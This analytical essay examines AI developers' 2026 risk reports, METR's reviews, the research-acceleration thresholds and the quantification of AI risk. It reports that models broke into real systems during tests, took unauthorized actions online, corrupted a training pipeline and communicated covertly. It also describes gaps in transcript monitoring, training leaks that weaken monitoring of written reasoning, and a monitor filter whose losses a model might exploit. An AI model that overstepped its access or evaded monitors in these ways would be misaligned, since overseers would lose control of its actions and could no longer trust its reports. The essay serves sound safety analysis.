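Nobody can yet check a developer's forecast of catastrophe against outcomes, even when the developer gives numbers. Anthropic's August report, as thezvi describes it, includes a rough calculation for novel biological weapons. It gives each capable state or group a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of release per decade. For one such actor, these multiply to between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per decade. Ten actors would raise the range to between one in 20,000 and one in 50, which are the lowest and highest estimates that thezvi quotes from the report. A decade without such an attack would be only 1.02 times as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest.

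The inputs are easier to test. For instance, thezvi thinks the first range is too low for large states, based on the historical record. Later evidence is also relevant to several claims that Anthropic and OpenAI relied on when judging their models. The table shows how Anthropic's ratings changed between its two 2026 reports.

| Risk | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
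| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, and February's rating revised to low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Unchanged |

ai.rud.is counts only two increases, because it treats the rating for automated research as "low" all along. February's summary table rated that risk "very low", but the argument supporting the rating called it "low for the time being". Anthropic hasn't defined the difference, so a reader can't tell whether there was a third increase.

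### The February survey on automated research

In February, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model scored near the top of most relevant tests, so the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if the company modestly improved the tools around it.

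The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected to the width of this range in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not have supported "very low". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting employees write any percentage.

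Five of the 16 employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, while others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

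Following up on only the high answers can also bias a survey. If three of the other eleven employees had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have caught it. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

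METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The February verdict therefore seems to have been right, but that is little reason to trust the next one if Anthropic reaches it in the same way.

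METR's other main objection proved more important. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could still speed up research dramatically, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. By November, Anthropic had declared that it met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, although in August it still judged that its models could not replace its research staff.

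### Acceleration near a factor of two

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

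The public version of the August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

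METR published two documents on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold by then. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published figures come mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa report these estimates:

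| Method | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 |
| Values that would not have surprised METR's team | 1.3 or 3 |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or method. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later pace look faster.

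We can't tell from these figures whether the true speed-up was above or below two. If 1.3 and 3 were the ends of a 90% range, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, there would be about a 48% chance that the true figure exceeded two. The August statement may have been correct, but a reader would not have guessed from "not yet" that the odds were close to even.

The answer also depends on how one reads the threshold. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the total speed-up is 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72 times the earlier one. That is clearly too little if AI must double the pace by itself, but if the pace only has to double with AI as the main cause, the total of 1.9 is almost enough. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

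At the start of November, Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the declaration doesn't settle whether the August statement about observed progress was wrong.

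Crossing the threshold also doesn't contradict the "low" rating. Anthropic describes the threshold as a potential early warning. The outcome Anthropic fears most is a self-reinforcing acceleration equivalent to multiplying its resources by between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year. A doubled pace is far from that, although Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound quickly.

Independent researchers underestimated the acceleration too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump, after which progress continued at its old pace. Scores for unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, but outsiders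 didn't have them.

### What employees report about their own speed

Anthropic's surveys of its staff give much larger estimates of the speed-up. The average in an April 2026 survey was a factor of 4, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which compares it with the 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's later experiment with programmers. In informal polls in October, employees estimated a speed-up of about 12 times in their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

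A twelvefold speed-up for researchers could be consistent with a doubled pace of progress. Cotra assumes that capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

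Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that each researcher's output had more than doubled, if standard economic assumptions hold and the newer code was as good as the older code and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

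These calculations show only that the surveys could be right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the employees answered and how long they spent on it, and suggests that Anthropic drop such surveys from its reports if it doesn't find them informative. Without the question's wording, an outsider can't tell whether an employee who answers 12 means that coding is twelve times as fast or that a whole research project is.

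Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning about the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid releasing information that could speed up competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where a removal mattered, so readers do have a second expert opinion.

### Misalignment and incidents found late

Axios reported that Anthropic attributed August's higher misalignment rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, but thezvi quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". He disagrees and is inclined to call the risk medium.

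On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. It later disclosed a fourth, which had happened before the others, in January 2026, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The February report centred on that model, so the evidence already existed when Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage, but nobody at the company had found it. Anthropic cited incidents of this kind when it raised the rating in August, so it might have chosen a higher rating in February if it had known about the January incident.

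Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the batch that contained the January incident. Anthropic says staff discovered that batch in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

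Finding all four is encouraging, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time if the detections were independent. They probably weren't independent, because all four incidents came from tests by one partner and may have left similar traces. A different kind of incident could be harder for the same search to find.

The incidents are better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about catastrophic intentions. Anthropic had told the models that their tasks were simulations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two flaws in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both flaws before. The incidents therefore mainly raise u, the fraction of harm left unmitigated in the August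 report's formula, for misalignment that Anthropic already knew about.

How much the incidents should raise the risk estimate depends on whether they are independent. If monitoring catches 90% of serious misbehaviour, it misses a given case 10% of the time, and if it catches 50%, it misses half the time. One miss is therefore 5 times as likely at the lower catch rate, and four independent misses would be 625 times as likely. Because the incidents shared a misconfiguration, the right ratio is much closer to 5. The incidents also occurred in tests on a partner's system, so they reveal less about how well Anthropic monitors its staff's ordinary use of AI.

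A fifth incident weakens the explanation that one faulty setup caused all of them. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. As in the other cases, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, so the incident is weak evidence about what customers could make it do.

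The August report also contains direct measurements of the monitoring system. According to thezvi, a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases discarded most of the real detections. Repeated misbehaviour would still be detected if those losses were random, but he worries that they follow a pattern a model could learn to exploit.

Anthropic has been wrong more than once about another input, the reliability of its models' written reasoning. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intent, which works less well if training has rewarded a model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic found that its reward calculations had accidentally included the reasoning in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. It thinks these leaks substantially damaged monitoring of Mythos Preview's reasoning. It acknowledged that it had previously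 believed it had removed almost all such leaks, "only to discover additional sources". Given that record, it should expect to find more.

METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked it or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could not have found the missing January transcripts. Anthropic found them because it was preparing raw material for METR, before METR had examined anything.

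### Biological safeguards that were not running

The February report listed real-time classifiers, which block dangerous requests, among the safeguards against known biological weapons. It also stated that Anthropic manually vetted users it exempted from the classifiers. But the eleven-month gap on the contractors' platforms was still open in February. Constantin considers this gap more serious than the higher misalignment rating or the existence of Model 2.

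After discovering the gap, Anthropic changed its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". The change concerns the same models in the same month, so it can't reflect newer and more capable models, as most other rating changes could. It is the clearest case of Anthropic conceding that a published estimate was too low.

A gap in coverage matters more when the safeguards are otherwise strong. Suppose 1% of traffic bypasses the classifiers. If they block 95% of the dangerous requests they check, the gap raises the share that gets through from 5% to 5.95%, or by about a fifth. If they block 99.9%, the gap raises the share from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or eleven times as much. An analyst who measures a classifier's accuracy precisely but doesn't check where it runs could underestimate the share of dangerous requests that gets through by a factor of ten.

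The calculation assumes that dangerous requests are as common among contractors as elsewhere, but they are probably rarer. If Anthropic's search would have caught every case, finding no clearly concerning misuse among about 50,000 people would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one in 17,000. But people hired to rate a model's answers are not a sample of would-be attackers, and an attacker who learned of the gap might have sought such a job.

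WDBO reported in September that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The August report also describes a small number of contractors who obtained unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Neither report gives a rate of attempts or tests how often safeguards stop a determined attacker, but both rule out an estimate of zero for attempts or failures.

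### OpenAI's classifications and containment

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model rated "high" needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and a model rated "critical" also needs them during development. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as "high" in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish.

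Six months later, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Astra's designation shows how soon a classification can become irrelevant to the models a company is working on. It doesn't show that the February classification was wrong, because Astra is a different and stronger model. In both cases OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a capability, so neither classification is a claim that the model had it.

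The 2026 incidents are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's assumptions about containment. The framework ties most safeguards for "high" models to their release, but these models caused harm while still inside the company. thezvi describes a series of failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models also corrupted OpenAI's training pipeline. He thinks most of the harm was incidental to what the models were trying to do, and criticizes Anthropic's threat model for focusing on harm that models intend.

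A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar cites OpenAI's report as acknowledging that an internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorized communication by the models as early as late May. The company did not escalate it. A risk model that assumed OpenAI would detect the behaviour would have been correct, but it would also have needed a separate probability that someone would recognize what the behaviour meant.

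OpenAI had not published a numerical forecast, so none of this contradicts one. The hack also falls far short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

### Precautions that may have been unnecessary

Developers have also treated models as more dangerous than their evidence showed. Anthropic activated its stronger ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. According to gentic.news, Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for known biological weapons but not for novel ones, and it introduced protections for both. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "high" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence.

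The laboratory trial with novices provides some later evidence on the 2025 decisions, since it found no sign that models of that period helped participants. The protections may therefore have prevented little harm by novices. But the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled the success rate, and Anthropic's threshold concerned people with basic technical training, who might benefit more than novices.

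Excessive caution is easier to measure in a classifier, which can block harmless requests. If one biology request in 100,000 were dangerous, a classifier that blocked 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones would block about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. The retraining shows that the first version blocked more than Anthropic wanted, but not that Anthropic had overestimated the risk of an attack.

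A precaution that proves unnecessary isn't always a mistake, either. If a developer protects models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, about nine in ten will turn out to be safe, even if the estimates were perfectly calibrated. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the probabilities behind their precautions, so outsiders can't tell whether they were too cautious.

### The direction of the errors

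When later evidence has challenged a developer's judgement of risk, it has usually pointed to more danger or faster progress than the developer had stated. This is true of the acceleration estimate, the detection of misbehaviour, the biological classifiers and OpenAI's containment. If developers were equally likely to overestimate and underestimate risk, four independent cases would all be underestimates only one time in sixteen. But these four aren't independent, because three come from Anthropic and both companies were testing models whose abilities were growing quickly.

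Only two of the challenges concern a rating or threshold for the same models on the same date. Anthropic conceded one when it revised its February rating for known weapons. In the other, METR thought the July models might already have crossed the acceleration threshold, a disagreement about a figure close to the cut-off. METR agreed with Anthropic's broader verdicts on automated research both times, and no later event has contradicted those verdicts.

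Commercial interest can't explain all the errors, since Greenblatt and METR's team also underestimated the acceleration. gentic.news suggests a structural reason. If a company treats a threshold as uncrossed until its tests prove otherwise, weak tests will tend to make it miss a crossing. Anthropic's survey worked this way, because any answer below 50% counted toward ruling the capability out.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Excess caution is less likely to come to light than a missed risk. The owner of a hacked website may complain, but a researcher whose harmless question a classifier blocks will probably just ask elsewhere, and a company that delays a model unnecessarily may never find out. Most of the cases come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes long risk reports, searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and gave METR access to internal data. A developer that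 did none of this could have made more mistakes without any of them becoming known.

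## Which decisions numbers improve and which they mislead

Developers use risk estimates to decide which safeguards to build, when to strengthen them and whether to release a model. An estimate that is too uncertain for one of these decisions can be good enough for another, so the case for quantifying a risk depends on the decision.

### One estimate, two decisions

Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% to 1% chance that its new model will enable a mass-casualty attack in the coming year. It has time to build only one safeguard. A filter on the model's answers would prevent 70% of such attacks, and identity checks on customers would prevent 40%. The developer has also promised not to release a model with an annual risk above 0.1%. These figures are invented.

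| Risk with no safeguard | Risk with filter | Risk with identity checks | Better safeguard | Release with filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.06% | Filter | Yes |
| 0.316% | 0.095% | 0.19% | Filter | Yes, narrowly |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | Filter | No |

If the starting risk is r, the filter leaves 0.3r and the checks leave 0.6r, so the filter is better in every row, whatever r is. The release decision does depend on r because it compares 0.3r with a fixed limit, and it changes from yes to no when r passes 0.33%.

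Using a single best guess doesn't solve the problem. The middle row uses the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale and passes. But if the developer's uncertainty is spread evenly on that scale, its overall probability of an attack is the average over the range, 0.39%. The filter reduces this to 0.117%, which fails. The average is the right figure to compare with a limit on probability, but a developer that wanted to pass could publish the midpoint without changing its beliefs.

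The comparison between safeguards is only this robust when both act on the same risk. Suppose the developer were choosing between the filter and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The risk from customer misuse is 0.2%, and the risk from theft is between 0.05% and 0.5%. If each measure prevents 70% of the attacks it is meant to stop, the filter removes 0.14 percentage points of risk and the protection removes between 0.035 and 0.35. The developer needs a better estimate of the theft risk before it can choose.

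The absolute risk also matters when a developer decides whether a safeguard is worth its cost. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a report on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that costs $500,000 and reduces users' success in getting dangerous help from a model by 10%. If harm falls in proportion, the technique pays for itself only when the expected harm without it is above $5 million. An estimate of $2 million to $20 million would therefore not settle whether the technique is worth its cost.

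### The case for numbers

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* shows how stating a probability can reveal the risk tolerance implicit in a capability threshold. It describes a typical conversation about Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. One person considers them inadequate because an attack that could kill more than a million people is still quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when pressed, calls that acceptable because inaction would be at least as risky. They may therefore disagree about how much risk is acceptable rather than how well the protections work, and no test of the model can settle how much risk is acceptable. The 5% estimate also lets a listener calculate that the second person is accepting 50,000 expected deaths.

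Numbers make disagreements specific enough to investigate. METR could challenge Anthropic's description of its research speed-up because the threshold was stated as a factor of two, but nobody can challenge a risk estimate of "very low" in the same way.

A numerical limit can also restrain a company that sets it before estimating the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. It recommends risk thresholds, limits on the probability and severity of harm. If the limits for different dangers use the same units, such as expected deaths, a company can also see whether it is accepting far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Capability thresholds don't allow this comparison, because a hacking test and a virology test have no common unit.

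Even rough numbers can expose a value judgement. Caputo and colleagues describe risk tiers, categories of expected harm that each have safeguards assigned in advance. In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. If the boundary represents a fixed amount of expected harm, the serious harm must count as between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one (0.85/0.05 and 0.95/0.01). A member of the public could reasonably object to that ratio, but would have no ratio to examine if the tiers were defined only as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

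SaferAI draws its historical argument from nuclear power, where engineers' early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism and led to better ones. Touzet and colleagues date the approach to a 1975 study of reactor safety. The Three Mile Island accident four years later involved the kind of combined equipment failures and human errors that the new methods could model and the older ones had struggled to predict. This is a good reason to tolerate crude first estimates. But AI developers may not improve their estimates as quickly as nuclear engineers, who could test pumps and valves and knew how the parts of a reactor fitted together.

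### The case against numbers

A company that has to keep risk below a limit can adjust its estimate instead of its AI model. In a risk model that multiplies ten factors, reducing each by a fifth lowers the result by 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Each change could be well within the range of expert opinion, so a reviewer who checked the factors one at a time might accept them all. Koessler and colleagues warn that because risk estimation is subjective, companies can produce the results they want with an "added veneer of plausibility".

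A single figure also may not show who supplied the inputs. In the survey on AI-enabled worms, the median probability of a $10 billion worm if AI gained the specified capability was 41% among experts and 15% among superforecasters. A company with a 20% limit could pass or fail depending on which group it asked, and a reader who saw only the result would not know that the company could choose between groups.

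The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once applied separate limits of 30 in a million to three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI company whose 0.1% limit applied to each danger separately could split a 0.3% risk into four categories of 0.075% and meet the limit in each. A limit on harm within 12 months would not cover a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

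The most serious objection to numerical risk estimates is that they can make readers think the limits of what could go wrong are known. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer contrast AI with a construction project. Engineers can estimate the worst outcome of a bridge collapse reasonably well, and it won't kill a billion people. Leading AI developers discuss outcomes as bad as human extinction, and nobody knows all the ways a new model might cause harm. A company that adds up the risks it has listed may therefore leave out most of the total risk.

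Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, including risks it has not identified, even if the figure is a guess. Their example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the danger well enough. They argue that a supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have justified the omission, but a lack of understanding did not.

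An estimate of unidentified risks has to rest mostly on judgement, but it is still useful to report it separately. If a company put its identified risks at 0.05% and its unidentified ones at 0.2%, readers would see that refining the first figure could hardly change the total. Collman and colleagues want such figures because they expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence, and think honest estimates would show that continued development is reckless. A developer that considers its risk negligible should be equally willing to publish its calculation.

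### Words and risk matrices

Verbal ratings have these problems too. A company can choose "low" over "moderate" to stay within a limit, without revealing who made the choice or which dangers the rating leaves out. Readers also interpret the same word differently.

Many organisations combine verbal ratings in a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each pairing of probability and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Even a matrix with numerical boundaries can do this:

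| | Loss below $10 million | Loss of $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 10% or more | Medium | High |
| Probability below 10% | Low | Medium |

Suppose a company uses this matrix to rank three invented risks:

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 9% | $9 million | $810,000 | Low |
| Service outage | 12% | $1 million | $120,000 | Medium |
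| Lawsuit | 0.5% | $12 million | $60,000 | Medium |

The data leak has by far the largest expected loss, but it gets the lowest rating because it falls just below both boundaries, so the company would deal with it last. The matrix also gives the same "medium" rating to the lawsuit and to a 9% chance of losing $10 billion, even though the second has an expected loss 15,000 times as large.

In this example, the less likely risks have larger losses. Cox found that in such cases a matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking risks less accurately than a random choice would. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this combination of frequent small risks and rare large ones is quite common. AI developers face it too, since minor misuse is frequent and catastrophes should be extremely rare.

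Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. More rows and columns would separate more pairs, but a company that knows the probabilities and losses can multiply them instead. If it doesn't know them, it has to guess which cell each risk belongs in, and two people may guess differently. A matrix is still a convenient way to display risks, as long as nobody uses it to decide which to reduce first.

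### Between a fixed limit and no number

Caputo and colleagues recommend quantitative estimates where modelling is possible. They consider cyberattacks a good candidate because organisations already record incidents, and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably appear before major ones. Where an estimate's error bars would be "unacceptably large", they recommend systematic scenarios instead. The full scenario would define the highest tier, and its partial occurrence would define lower ones. Where scenarios are impossible too, they recommend capability thresholds.

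This is a sensible order of preference, but whether error bars are too large depends on the decision as well as the risk. In the filter example, the tenfold range is too wide for the release decision but doesn't affect the choice of safeguard. A developer that refused to quantify the risk because the estimate was too imprecise for the release decision would lose a useful comparison of safeguards.

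Caputo and colleagues also suggest safety buffers, which require more caution when measurements are less certain. The developer in the example could require the top of its range to meet the 0.1% limit. The filter would then fail, because it leaves a risk of up to 0.3%. The developer would have to add safeguards or find evidence that narrowed the range, so it would no longer benefit from uncertainty.

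Koessler and colleagues prefer to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how harm could occur and estimates the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. After that, it tests its models against the capability threshold, because capability is easier to measure than risk. The company uses risk estimates to help set the threshold, but it may overrule an estimate it has good reason to distrust.

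Uncertainty remains under this arrangement, because an error in the risk model could put the capability threshold in the wrong place for every later model. But the company makes the estimate before it knows which model the threshold will delay, so it is less tempted to adjust the estimate, though Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that some temptation remains.

They would also allow risk thresholds to influence release decisions directly, as one consideration among several. Crossing a threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. These responses suit an uncertain estimate because an unnecessary notice or test is much less disruptive than an unnecessary cancellation of a release.

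Some industries use two risk limits. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company whose risk falls between the limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the AI developer's limits were 1% and 0.01%, its whole estimated range with the filter, from 0.03% to 0.3%, would fall between them, so the same rule would apply at either end of the range. But the developer would again need to know the absolute risk to judge whether the cost of another safeguard was grossly disproportionate.

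Safety cases can draw on numbers without depending on them entirely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues propose using risk models as evidence for particular claims in a safety case, such as that the developer has identified and estimated every major hazard. Other claims could rest on tests or compliance with standards.

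Touzet and colleagues don't want safety cases to replace risk models, because someone arguing that a system is safe looks for enough evidence to support that conclusion, not for every way the system could fail. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks such arguments would work better if their authors tried to show that the system was unsafe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

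Another compromise is to publish a range and a worst case. Touzet and colleagues recommend a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. Its lower levels identify a hazard, its worst case and a plausible upper bound on the damage. The higher levels add a best estimate, then a loss exceedance curve, then a family of curves that shows how far the experts disagree. With those curves, a regulator could check how many experts put the risk below the limit, instead of relying on an average that might match nobody's opinion.

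A worst case is useful even without a probability, but only if the analyst has looked hard enough for it. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tried to make an open model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by training it. This tests how capable the model could become with the methods OpenAI used, but doesn't set an upper limit on the harm.

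For the worst failures, some industries set requirements that don't depend on a probability. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme bases certification on evidence from measurements and tests, and excludes probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the worst AI risks but acknowledge that developers can't provide them for current models. Until developers can, a rule such as mandatory protection for model weights can ensure that a safeguard exists without guaranteeing that it will work.

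### Who makes the estimate

AI companies currently estimate the risks of their own products and, without regulation, also decide how much risk is acceptable. Collman and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to understate the danger, because an honest estimate could discourage investors and prompt governments to intervene. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk. These arguments about incentives don't prove that any particular estimate is dishonest.

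The conflict matters more for some decisions than for others. In the filter example, a developer that understated the starting risk by half would still choose the better safeguard but might release a model that should have failed. A developer could also bias the choice of safeguard by exaggerating how well the cheaper one works. An outside reviewer with limited time should therefore focus on the starting risk before a release decision, and on the safeguards' measured effectiveness when comparing them.

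Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of an estimate to different assessors, so that no one person would control the total. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much AI helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. But an assessor who works for the company would still know whether it prefers a higher or lower estimate, and separate assessors may overlook a cause that affects several steps at once. Outside assessors would help with the company's influence, but someone would still have to examine the whole risk model for shared causes.

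Giving the entire job to a regulator wouldn't work well either. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weak points. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Koessler and colleagues say regulators may also need to make their own estimates to check a company's. The proposals for quantification are less independent of each other than they look, since several SaferAI researchers helped write *Risk Tiers*, as did Jonas Schuett, a co-author of *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

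Caputo and colleagues think that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it. Limiting each company's risk would not be enough. If ten developers each had an independent 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%, even if every developer stayed within its limit.

Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to determine what the limit for AI should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A company free to choose its own precedent could justify almost any limit, even if independent experts estimated the risk.

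## How an estimate can be checked afterwards

If an event has the same probability p every year, the chance of going n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest annual probability consistent with n years without the event, at 95% confidence. When n is more than about 30, the result is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim that the annual risk is one in a thousand from outcomes alone, a developer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

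Ten years without the event would rule out only annual probabilities above 26%. They would barely help distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, because the chance of ten such years is 0.904 at the higher risk and 0.990 at the lower. It would take about 330 years without the event to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which few people expect of AI.

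### Kupiec's test

A value-at-risk limit gives an analyst more to work with, because losses should sometimes exceed it. A company should exceed a 99% annual limit in about one year in a hundred. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of whether such breaches happen at the promised rate. If x breaches occur in T periods and the promised rate is α, the test statistic is

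LR = 2 ln[ (x/T)ˣ(1 − x/T)^(T−x) / (αˣ(1 − α)^(T−x)) ].

The fraction compares how likely the record is under the observed breach rate with how likely it is under the promised rate. LR is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they diverge. Analysts usually reject the limit if LR is above 3.84, which should happen about 5% of the time when the limit is accurate.

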